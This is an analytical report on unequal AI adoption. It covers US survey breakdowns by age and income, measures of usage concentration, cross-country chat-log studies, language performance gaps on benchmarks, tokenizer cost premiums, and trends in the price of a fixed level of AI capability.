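National averages hide large differences between people in the same country. Surveys show these differences better than company records do, because respondents can report their age and income. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, conducted in February 2026. About half (49%) said yes when asked whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot".

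### Age, income, sex and education in the United States

Chatbot use varies most by age. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and older. By family income, 66% of adults in the upper tier use them, 49% in the middle and 41% in the lower. (For a household of three, the lower tier ends at about $52,000 a year and the upper starts at about $156,000.) The youngest group is 2.9 times as likely to use a chatbot as the oldest, and the upper tier is 1.6 times as likely as the lower. Microsoft's ratio between the Global North and the Global South is 1.8, so differences within one rich country can be about as large as those between rich and developing countries.

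Asian Americans are more likely to use chatbots (70%) than White, Black and Hispanic adults (46% to 49%). The difference between men (50%) and women (47%) is within sampling error.

Pew's 49% is far above Microsoft's estimate that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in the same quarter. The gap would be even larger if Pew's sample excluded people over 64, who use chatbots least. Part of the gap comes from Pew's wording, since someone who opens a chatbot twice a year can say they "ever use" one. Still, the gap supports the suspicion that Microsoft's figures are too low.

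Evidence on education is weaker, because Pew's table of chatbot users has no breakdown by schooling. According to Futurism, just over half of the people who used AI at work in an earlier Pew survey had a bachelor's degree, but it would be more useful to know what share of graduates use AI. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 67% of graduates had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 57% of all adults. If graduates are a little over a third of adults, about 51% of non-graduates had used it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites earlier research that found urban hotspots of AI use and lagging rural regions in the United States and other OECD countries.

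Whether these gaps are a problem depends partly on why people don't use AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, privacy for 54%, doubts about accuracy for 45%, not knowing how for 29% and fear of others' judgement for 3%. The list didn't include price, so the survey can't show how many people don't use AI because of its price.

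In lower-income families, 20% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% in upper-income families. Among adults who had heard of chatbots, 51% in lower-income families and 69% in upper-income families used them, assuming that only those adults used them. If awareness in lower-income families rose to 96% and the 51% rate held, use there would rise from 41% to 49%, closing about a third of the 25-point gap with upper-income families. This estimate is probably too high, since people who had heard nothing about chatbots by 2026 are likely to be less interested in them than average.

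### A gap that grew and then stopped growing

The online appendix to the same study, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), has figures on ChatGPT use by age since 2023. The last two columns of the table compare the youngest group with the oldest.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% | 37 | 7.2 |
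| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 42 | 3.2 |

The ratio fell every year, while the gap in percentage points grew until 2025 and then narrowed. The gap between rich and poor countries could do the same. The narrowing since 2025 is uncertain, because a six-point drop is small enough to be sampling error and Pew changed its question in 2026 from "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" to which chatbots people "ever use". Sampling error and the new question are less likely to explain the change among people in their thirties and forties, who went from 17 points behind the youngest adults to 6.

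### How the question changes the answer

A single survey can produce very different estimates of how many people use AI. All the figures below come from Gottfried and colleagues or follow from their tables.

| Measure | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Interact with AI of any kind several times a week or more | 66% |
| Ever use a chatbot | 49% |
| Use a chatbot several times a week or more | 34% |
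| Use a chatbot daily | 24% |
| Use a chatbot for tasks at work | 22% |

Pew reports that 38% of employed people use AI for work. Employed people make up 59% of the sample, and excluding everyone else removes most of the oldest group, which hides much of the age gap.

In the earlier survey that Futurism describes, one worker in six used AI for at least some of their work. Part of the rise to 38% reflects a broader definition of use, which includes using a chatbot for the occasional task.

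Polls of weekly use have a similar problem. Digital Applied cites one by the research firm SSRS, also from February 2026, in which 52% of Americans used AI platforms every week. That is more than the share who "ever" use a chatbot in Pew's survey. Respondents may have had different ideas of what counts as using AI. In Pew's sample, 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and some of them may count that.

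Differences between groups tend to grow as the definition of a user gets stricter. Men are 1.06 times as likely as women to use chatbots at all, but 1.35 times as likely to use them daily (27% against 20%). Among chatbot users, 54% of men and 43% of women use them daily. Asian Americans are about 1.5 times as likely as White Americans to use chatbots and at least twice as likely to use them daily. Surveys that measure only whether people have tried AI will therefore tend to understate these differences.

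### From counting users to measuring amounts

Counting users understates how unequal AI use is, and Pew's data on frequency give a rough idea of by how much. 4% of American adults say they use chatbots almost constantly, 12% more than once a day, 8% about once a day, 10% a few times a week and 15% less often. If these answers mean 300, 90, 30, 15 and 2 uses a month, the 16% of adults in the top two groups account for 84% of all use. The Gini coefficient is then 0.83, compared with 0.51 if all users used chatbots equally often. The monthly figures are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on them. If "almost constantly" means only 150 uses a month, the Gini is still 0.79.

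For much the same reason, Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher, measured internet access in bandwidth per person instead of subscriptions. AI has no agreed equivalent of bandwidth, and each candidate measure has its own bias.

Messages per person are the easiest measure of AI use to count, but they become less informative as agents spread. In Anthropic's data from the spring of 2026, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating work to an agent, the median session that produced one took a single prompt. Counting messages would make the person using the agent appear to use AI far less.

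Time spent can understate how much people use AI, because delegating work to it saves time. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records and compared men and women in similar occupations. Women spent more active time in chat than men, but the share of their sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower, so which group uses Claude more deeply depends on the measure. Only 12% of the linked sample were women, and Anthropic excluded infrequent users, so these figures don't describe the wider population.

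Token counts include work by agents as well as conversation. A chat about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Token use also tends to rise with wages, though only loosely. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do such tasks, and those in the top third by wage used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the bottom third. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

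Token counts don't distinguish between weak and strong models, although larger models generally need more compute per token. People used Opus, the strongest class of Claude models in these data, in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of other conversations. People who delegate to agents therefore probably have an even larger share of compute than of tokens. The share of people on paid plans is a cruder measure. It shows how many people have higher limits and a wider choice of models, but it depends on what people can afford as well as how much they want to use AI, and it misses those whose employers pay.

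The most direct measure of concentration would be the share of all tokens used by the top 1% or 10% of users. OpenAI's sevenfold ratio between heavy and typical ChatGPT Plus subscribers is only a partial measure, because it leaves out free users and the very heaviest users.

Only the companies can calculate such shares, and to combine their data they would need a way to recognize the same person across products. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most data on real use, and that outsiders must choose between the labs' own analyses and public datasets that skew towards casual use. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups design studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. The groups saw only aggregated results and studied how people collaborate with AI, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves. None examined how use is divided among users.

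### What people in richer and poorer countries use AI for

Comparable surveys are scarce in poorer countries, so the best evidence on what people there do with AI comes from chat logs. Daepp and Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations by 54,841 users of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot in 227 countries and territories, from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, to study people who came back to the chatbot rather than those who tried it once. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, so India and Iceland could contribute equal numbers of users. This helps in comparing countries, but the sample does not represent the world's users.

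The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to sort conversations. It first summarized what a user's conversations revealed about the person, then assigned each conversation to schooling, paid work (including job searches), household tasks, personal care or leisure, or marked it as unclear. On a test set of 756 conversations, two human coders agreed with each other 70% of the time. The model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 65%. The model was about as reliable as a person, but many conversations are hard to classify.

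In two thirds of the countries, most users used the chatbot mainly for schoolwork. This use was more common in poorer countries, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between GDP per person and the share of users who mainly did schoolwork. The correlation was −0.38 for paid work and 0.69 for leisure. Household tasks and personal care also rose with income, but together they were the main use for fewer than 10% of users. Of the people who used the chatbot for schoolwork, 58% devoted most of their conversations to it, compared with 31% for leisure.

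Researchers found the reverse for the early internet, where disadvantaged users spent more of their time on entertainment and advantaged users spent more on news and email. Daepp and Slaughter give three possible explanations. Students may be the first to adopt AI everywhere, and poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption. People in rich countries may use paid products for their jobs and keep the free chatbot for leisure. Or people in poorer countries may have different needs.

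Anthropic's data from November 2025 help separate these explanations. Coursework again makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, with the highest share in Indonesia, and personal use makes up a larger share in richer ones. But work makes up more of Claude use in richer countries, the opposite of what Daepp and Slaughter found. This fits the second explanation well, since Claude is one of the products to which professionals in rich countries may have moved their work. The results on paid work may therefore reflect who chooses which chatbot more than what people in each country need from AI.

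The result on schooling is better supported because it appears in both datasets, though two features of the Copilot study may exaggerate it. First, the sample covers the northern summer, when students in many rich countries are on holiday. Second, the classifier counts any formal question that could appear in an assignment as schooling, so it may mislabel questions from people who write formally in a second language as schoolwork. This would matter most in Asia and Africa, where people used English with the chatbot more than their knowledge of English would predict.

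The people in these samples may also be unrepresentative of their countries. Anthropic suggests that in countries with little AI use, the first users tend to be technical people and students, while casual users start later. A poor country can therefore appear to use AI in more sophisticated ways than a rich one because most of its people don't use it yet.

### The education level of prompts and answers

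How people write to AI may affect the answers they get. For the same report, Anthropic had Claude estimate the years of education needed to understand each prompt and each answer. The averages for prompts and answers were highly correlated (0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states). Anthropic concludes that Claude can give highly sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated, which would favour countries with more educated populations.

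In Anthropic's later data, the correlation was still 0.87 across individual conversations, so averaging is not the main reason it is high. Averaging often raises correlations because it removes much of the variation between individual cases. Answers were about one year of education above the prompts on average, with the widest gap (2.6 years) for images and graphics and almost none for academic papers.

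More seriously, a higher reading level may not mean a better answer. A question about enzyme kinetics needs a more technical answer than one about boiling eggs, whoever asks it, so the correlation would be high even if Claude served everyone equally well. The measure also describes the text rather than the user's education, and highly educated people can ask simple questions. In the data from November 2025, Claude rated its own work as successful in 70% of conversations on tasks that required less than a high school education and 66% of those at college level. Across countries, success was lower where prompts were more sophisticated, perhaps because people with more education attempt harder tasks.

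A better test would compare what people with different levels of education could do after asking for help with the same problem.

### Practice or ability?

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. In a sample from one week in February, the longer-standing users' conversations were successful about 5 percentage points more often, again by Claude's own assessment. Part of this difference came from what the two groups asked for, since it fell to about 3 points within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis. It was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, type of use, language and country.

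Anthropic observed all users in the same week and did not follow anyone over time, so its data can't show whether experienced users were any worse when they started. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* still treats the data as proof that people improve with practice. Experienced users are 8.7 points less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it at that, and more likely to refine the result over several rounds, which could be a learned habit. But Anthropic warns that early users may have been more technical to begin with, and that people who got poor results may have left.

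A difference of this size could arise just because less successful users are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed at 80% of their tasks and half at 60%, for an average of 70%. Six months later, 40 of the more successful users and 20 of the others remain. Their average is 73.3%, although nobody has learned anything. Adjusting for task and country would not remove this effect, because people in the same country who bring Claude the same kind of task can differ greatly in ability.

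Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides separate evidence that ability matters. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that the more a person knows about the subject, the more work Claude does per instruction. A tax accountant doesn't need a year of practice with Claude to specify what a tax tool should do and notice when it is wrong. Learning may still contribute, but this finding makes selection a plausible explanation for at least part of early users' advantage.

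Following the same people from their first week would separate the effect of practice from the effect of who stays. If practice matters, their success should rise over the months, and by more than the success of newcomers using the same models at the same time. If the difference is due to who stays, the people who stayed should already have done better in their first week than those who later left. Anthropic has the records to make this comparison and expects to separate these effects better over time.

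How long the inequality lasts depends partly on why more experienced users get more out of AI. If people learn most of what they need in six months, latecomers can catch up by using AI, and the gap is mainly a delay. Anthropic is concerned that early advantages will reinforce themselves, but that would require the benefits of practice to keep growing. Comparing users who have more than six months' experience with those who have less can't show whether they do. If the difference comes from expertise people had before they used AI, giving everyone the same access and practice would leave much of it in place.

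## How well AI works in different languages

Two people can use the same chatbot on the same plan and get different service because one writes in English and the other in Oromo. Researchers measure the difference by giving a model the same test in several languages:

language gap = (score in English) − (score in the other language)

A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly in English and 65% in Swahili has a gap of 15 percentage points. Such gaps arise largely because models learn from text, much of it from the web. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of all web content is in English, the first language of about 5% of people. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are low-resource, meaning that little digital text is available for training.

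### Translated tests and local tests

The easiest way to make a multilingual test is to translate an English one. The questions are then the same in every language, so the scores are comparable, but translation errors can distort them. If a mistranslated question has no correct answer, the score in that language falls and the gap with English looks larger than it is. This happened with MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated from English into ten languages, and researchers released a corrected version in 2025. Translated questions also cover only the topics that the original writers chose, so a model could score the same in every language on a translated American test and still fail questions about Ghanaian law.

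The alternative is to collect questions that people wrote in each language. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, including 32 African and 14 Indian ones, from school exams, professional qualifications and regional licences such as driving tests. Native speakers checked the questions. The questions cover local knowledge, but their difficulty varies because those in one language may come from university exams and those in another from driving tests. Romanou and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores across languages.

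To estimate a gap anyway, they used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English and compared each model's scores on the two versions. Translation errors now lower the English score, so they make the gap look smaller. Some questions can hardly be translated. About 28,000 of them concern language and linguistics, and a question about which of four words is misspelt makes no sense once all four are in English.

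This may be why all four commercial models in the study did better in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of them, averaged 79.7% in the original languages and 71.2% in English. Questions about local culture may be easier to answer in the local language, but Gemini also did 5.6 points better in the original languages on mathematics, science and other subjects where the answer is the same everywhere. The model is unlikely to be better at physics in 90 other languages than in English, so flawed translations probably explain part of the result.

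### Has the gap narrowed?

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mathematics (the corrected MGSM), academic subjects (588 questions in each of 29 languages) and facts (ECLeKTic). The ECLeKTic questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, so the gap on facts is between the article's language and the other 11. The table gives each model's average score in the other languages, with the gap in brackets.

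| Model | Mathematics | Academic subjects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% (0.4) | 82.1% (−1.4) | 60.5% (8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% (−1.0) | 76.7% (5.8) | 45.2% (10.3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% (2.6) | 72.3% (6.6) | 25.4% (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.3% (1.4) | 59.4% (4.8) | 22.6% (5.5) |

The performance gap between languages has almost disappeared in mathematics and, for the best model, in academic subjects. It remains large for factual questions, at least without web search, which the test does not allow. A model can apply a method of reasoning in any language it can process, but its training data may contain a particular fact in only one.

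GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has the smallest gap on factual questions because it answers few of them correctly in any language. Gaps can grow as models improve, because weaker models have little ability to lose when the language changes. In academic subjects, Gemma 3, an earlier series of open-weight models from Google, has a gap of 2.7 points in its smallest version and 6.4 points in its largest. The smallest version averages 14% in the other languages, and guessing among ten options would give 10%.

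Bajpai and colleagues correct for this by asking each question ten times in every language and recording how often the model is right. They then fit a line:

(success rate in other languages) = H × (success rate in the original language)

The slope H is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score. If H is 0.9, a model that always answers a question correctly in the original language should answer it correctly 90% of the time in the others. The largest version of Gemma 3 scores 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the smallest.

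Models whose training data extend to January 2025 or later have a higher median H than older models, at 0.98 against 0.91 in mathematics, 0.88 against 0.73 in academic subjects and 0.75 against 0.65 for facts. Bajpai and colleagues nonetheless describe progress on facts as stalled, because the difference disappears if they count some of the newer models as older. A bigger weakness is that all eight older models are open-weight, while the newer group includes Gemini and Claude, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from the difference between open and commercial models. The newer models' training data may also have included the test questions.

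Comparing models of similar size from the same developer avoids most of this problem and shows smaller but still consistent gains. From the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, H rose from 0.77 to 0.85 in academic subjects and from 0.64 to 0.69 for facts. On locally written questions in subjects where the answer doesn't depend on the region, the gap also fell, from 4.0 to 1.2 points between these two models and from 7.3 to 4.8 points between similar-sized versions of Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

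Small open-weight models still have large performance gaps between English and other languages. Tiny Aya Global, a 2026 model with about 3 billion parameters built for multilingual use, scored 10.3 points lower in the original languages than in English on the same subjects. A model this size can run on cheap hardware without a subscription, so it would suit many people in poor countries, but it works much worse in their languages than in English.

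### African and South Asian languages

An average over many languages can hide much lower scores in a few. Gemini 3 Flash would still average 82.1% in academic subjects if it averaged 69% in the five African languages in the test (Afrikaans, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu) and 85% in the other 23. Older results suggest that its scores are likely lower in the African languages. Daepp and Slaughter averaged the scores of 15 models on a longer version of the test and found 64.6% for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for those of Africa.

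Romanou and colleagues publish separate scores for 20 of their 91 languages. They chose languages in which the ranking of models was either unusually close to the overall ranking or unusually far from it, so the list may leave out some of the languages in which models score highest or lowest. Among the 20, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest in Turkish (94.3%) and lowest in Oromo (23.3%). The table shows its scores for the South Asian and African languages on the list.

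| South Asian language | Score | African language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 92.2% | Dagbani (Ghana) | 56.0% |
| Nepali | 90.5% | Ga (Ghana) | 46.3% |
| Malayalam | 86.8% | Dangme (Ghana) | 46.1% |
| Telugu | 83.5% | Ewe (Ghana) | 45.1% |
| Kannada | 78.2% | Idoma (Nigeria) | 42.7% |
| Maithili | 37.1% | Jju (Nigeria) | 29.6% |
| | | Tangale (Nigeria) | 25.3% |
| | | Oromo (Ethiopia) | 23.3% |

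Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Gemini does no better than that in Oromo and Tangale. The highest Oromo score of any model in the study is 27%, from a version of Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters. This suggests that every model is guessing in Oromo or that the answer key has mistakes.

The Galician score is a reason to take such mistakes seriously. Models should handle Galician well because it is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, yet Gemini scored 31.7%. The Galician questions are probably either very hard or faulty, and the same could be true of some of the African ones. Still, scores are below 60% in all eight African languages on this list and above 75% in five of the six South Asian ones, and faulty questions are unlikely to explain so consistent a difference. Scores may be higher in the benchmark's other 24 African languages, which include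 Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, since they are missing from this list partly because the usual ranking of models holds in them.

A language gap also doesn't show what a model fails to know in every language. If a model gets a question about a Ghanaian festival wrong in both Ewe and English, the gap on that question is zero. Romanou and colleagues count the questions on which the models they tested, taken together, do no better than chance in either language. These make up 14% of questions about regional facts and culture overall, but 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria and 25% for Ethiopia. Most of the models in this count are open-weight and many are small, so the best commercial models probably know some of the answers. But even Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 86.4% on widely documented facts about a region and only 75.2% on knowledge found mainly in local sources. Better translation would help little,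 because the models would still lack the facts.

Speech technology matters most to people who can't read, but there is less data on it than on text. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, found published results on computer-generated speech for more than 630 languages, but in most of them the quality was about half that of the best English system. Performance also varies within a language. In tests of question answering on varieties of spoken Swahili, systems performed about 10% worse for speakers on the Tanzanian coast than for speakers in Kenya. These results predate today's models, and coverage has since grown. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a study of the language gap in AI agents, cites an open-source system that recognizes speech in more than 1,600 languages, though that count doesn't measure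 how accurate the system is in each.

### The token premium

A model can answer equally well in two languages and still cost more to use in one of them, because the same text can take more tokens in some languages than in others:

token premium = (tokens for a text in a language) / (tokens for the same text in English)

The premium comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its designers build a fixed vocabulary of character sequences that are common in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, many English words get their own token, while a word in Telugu or Amharic may break into several pieces, sometimes smaller than a letter.

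Suppose a language's premium is 3, so a report that takes 10,000 tokens in English takes 30,000 in that language. At a price of $2 per million input tokens, having a model read the report costs 2 cents in English and 6 cents in the other language. The model can also take in less text at once, because developers set that limit in tokens. A model with a limit of 200,000 tokens can read 20 of these reports in English but only six in the other language. Answers take longer too, since the model produces them token by token.

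The premium hardly affected the cost of reasoning tokens in two Gemini models. Bajpai and colleagues found that at least 95% of these tokens were in English, whatever the language of the question. The models used between 2% fewer and 19% more reasoning tokens for questions in the other languages. Suppose a question takes 1,000 tokens in English, the reasoning 2,000 and the answer 500, and output, including reasoning, costs $10 per million tokens. The total is 2.7 cents. In a language with a premium of 3 and 15% more reasoning, the total is 4.4 cents, or 1.6 times as much rather than three times. The full premium still applies to tasks with little reasoning, such as summarizing a long document, and to the limit on how much the model can read.

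The 3 in these examples is an assumption. Every model family has its own tokenizer, and developers sometimes replace it between generations. Larger vocabularies built from more multilingual text lower the premium, so a ratio measured on a 2023 model can be badly wrong for a 2026 one. Anyone with access to a tokenizer can measure the current ratio by tokenizing a text and its translation. A good comparison uses many kinds of text, because the premium for news articles may differ from that for text messages.

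### Counting speakers or counting languages

A single score for how well AI serves the world's languages has to give each language a weight. Indonesian has perhaps 200 million speakers, including those who learned it as a second language, Ewe about 5 million and Ga about 1 million. Counting speakers makes Indonesian 40 times as important as Ewe, and counting languages makes them equal. Blasi and colleagues cover both choices, and everything in between, with one formula:

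M = Σ (nᵢ^τ × uᵢ) / Σ nᵢ^τ

Here uᵢ is how well the technology works in language i, as a share of the best possible performance, and nᵢ is the number of people who speak it. The power τ (tau) sets how the languages are weighted. Every speaker counts equally if τ is 1, and every language counts equally if τ is 0, since any number to the power of 0 is 1. A power of 0.5 weights each language by the square root of its number of speakers.

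The table applies the formula to Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores of 87.2% in Indonesian, 45.1% in Ewe and 46.3% in Ga. The scores come from different exams, so the example is more useful for illustrating the formula than for ranking the languages. The last two columns compare a possible gain of 5 points in Indonesian with a possible gain of 20 points each in Ewe and Ga.

| Power τ | Weight of Indonesian | Overall score M | Gain from Indonesian +5 | Gain from Ewe and Ga +20 |
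|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (speakers) | 97% | 0.86 | 4.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.79 | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 0 (languages) | 33% | 0.60 | 1.7 points | 13.3 points |

The same model scores well when languages are weighted by their number of speakers (a power of 1) but only moderately when all languages are weighted equally (a power of 0). The choice of power also changes which of the two improvements is better, and at 0.5 they are almost equal. Subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing widens the gap between the model's scores, which become 0.81 with a power of 1 and 0.46 with a power of 0.

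If the goal is for people to benefit equally, weighting languages by their number of speakers is the natural choice, but it can hide a group that AI serves very badly. For example, raising the Ga score from 46% to 100% would add less than 0.3 points to the overall score. Weighting all languages equally keeps small groups visible and gives a language with a thousand speakers the same weight as Mandarin, which makes sense if the goal is to keep languages alive. Both methods ignore that many people speak more than one language, so a Ga speaker who is fluent in English may lose little when AI works badly in Ga.

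Researchers and companies may follow neither set of weights. Blasi and colleagues found that the size of the economy behind a language predicts the number of research papers on it better than its number of speakers does. They also found that papers covering more languages are not cited more often, so researchers have little professional incentive to include small languages.

### Does language affect whether people use AI?

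Misra and colleagues at Microsoft have tried to estimate how much language holds back AI adoption. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. The first group is also poorer and has less internet access, so the researchers compared it with countries that have similar GDP per person, electricity, internet access and age structure, giving more weight to the closest matches.

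The remaining difference in user share was 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). User share in the low-resource group was about 10%, so the researchers expect that use would be about 20% higher if language were not a barrier. The raw difference was 11.4 points, so most of it is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Four statistical methods gave estimates between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of the intervals barely include zero. After weighting, the comparison countries provide only about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries would. The researchers found no significant change in the effect between 2024 and 2025.

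Misra and colleagues conclude that language is an independent cause of lower AI use, but their design can't rule out that other differences between the countries explain it. They do not adjust for schooling, literacy or knowledge of English, which could affect AI use and which differ between countries with and without a widely written national language.

The classification of countries by language adds further doubt. A GPT-5 model extracted a single dominant language for each country from the CIA World Factbook. Nigeria, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource countries, although many people there mainly speak African languages. Indonesia counts as low-resource, even though the paper lists Indonesian among languages with a moderate amount of text.

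Mistakes like these usually make an effect look smaller because they blur the difference between the two groups. Microsoft's regional averages do the same, since they give Nigeria and Mali, in the high-resource group, the same user share as Ghana, Niger and Sierra Leone, in the low-resource group. The true effect could therefore be larger than 20%, although education could also explain part of it.

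Chat logs provide separate evidence that people respond to how well a model handles their language. In Daepp and Slaughter's data from 2024, languages in which models averaged less than about 65% on the academic test rarely appeared in conversations, and above that level use tended to rise with the score. Conversations in Arabic were less than a hundredth as common as those in English. Some speakers of these languages switched to English, which reduces the effect on adoption, but people who don't know English can't do this. Causation could also run in the other direction, since languages that people use more online give developers more text to train on and more reason to improve their models in those languages.

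### Did better models raise AI use in Asia?

In May 2026, Microsoft said that better support for local languages was one of the main reasons AI use had surged in Asia. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. Models had become better at Japanese. On a widely used test of academic knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80% a year later. On a harder version in 2025, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were only two points apart.

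Microsoft's evidence that better language performance raised adoption is mostly that use in Japan rose after new models came out. But the same releases brought other improvements. Microsoft's chart of Japanese adoption marks the launch of GPT-4o's image generator, which could attract people whatever language they speak. Microsoft also notes that national AI policies took effect over the same period.

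A comparison across countries gives the claim only weak support. Microsoft cites a benchmark in 14 languages besides English as evidence that models have improved. Twelve of the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest are in Asia, but only two of those 12, South Korea and Japan, have a main language in the benchmark. The benchmark also includes Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian, yet India, Bangladesh and Indonesia are not among the 15. El Salvador is among them, although models already handled Spanish, its main language, well. AI use grew by 31% in Laos, which Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* had given as an example of a country held back by its language. Models may have improved at Lao as well, but the benchmark does not test it.

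Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment. A new model usually reaches many countries at about the same time but improves more in some languages than in others. If language drives adoption, use should rise most where the model's score in the main language rose most, even among countries with similar incomes and internet access. Researchers could also check whether more conversations take place in the improved language. If existing users are only switching to it from English, the new model has made AI more convenient for them but hasn't brought in new users.

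## What a given level of capability costs, and who can afford it

People who can use AI in their own language must also be able to afford it. Claims about AI prices often seem to contradict each other because they refer to different prices. The lowest price for a capability that AI already had last year falls very fast, while the price of the newest models hardly falls at all.

### Calculating the price at fixed capability

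The price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen benchmark score. To find its trend, researchers choose a score, look up the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a line to the logarithm of the price:

ln(price) = a − b × (time in years)

The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year. Suppose in January model A scores 80% on a test at 30 cents a question and model B scores 60% at 2 cents. In July a company releases model C, which scores 78% at 3 cents. The price of a 75% score has fallen from 30 cents to 3 cents. The price of a 55% score is still 2 cents, and a score of 85% has no price yet because no model reaches it.

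*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied this method to five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The detailed data start in 2023, but coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021, according to the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

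Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. That is roughly 80-fold a year, far faster than the average. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a capability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

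### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers find very different rates. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *ai inference price trends*, the rate depended heavily on which milestone the researchers chose. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also held benchmark performance fixed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, use a hedonic regression instead, a method that statisticians developed for products whose quality keeps changing. In its simplest form it is:

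ln(price) = α + β × capability + (effect of the month)

The regression uses every model on sale with a known price and capability. The month effects show how much prices changed for models of equal capability.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Price per token of reaching a milestone | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a given score | 13-fold |
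| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark performance | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token across models, weighted by use | 3.3-fold (70%) |
| Zhu | List price per token across models, unweighted | 1.7-fold (40%) |

The estimates also cover different periods, but much of the disagreement arises because some track the cheapest model and others track the market as a whole. The higher rates apply to a buyer who knows about every new model and switches whenever a cheaper one is good enough. A buyer who keeps using the same model gains little. Zhu finds that the prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that they rose by about 11% a year when weighted by use, because the developers of Gemini 2.5 Flash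 and DeepSeek V4 Flash raised their low introductory prices once many people were using the models.

The lowest price is also sensitive to luck. If one of twenty cheap models scores unusually well on a test by chance, its price can become the lowest for that level of capability, even though the model is no better than the others.

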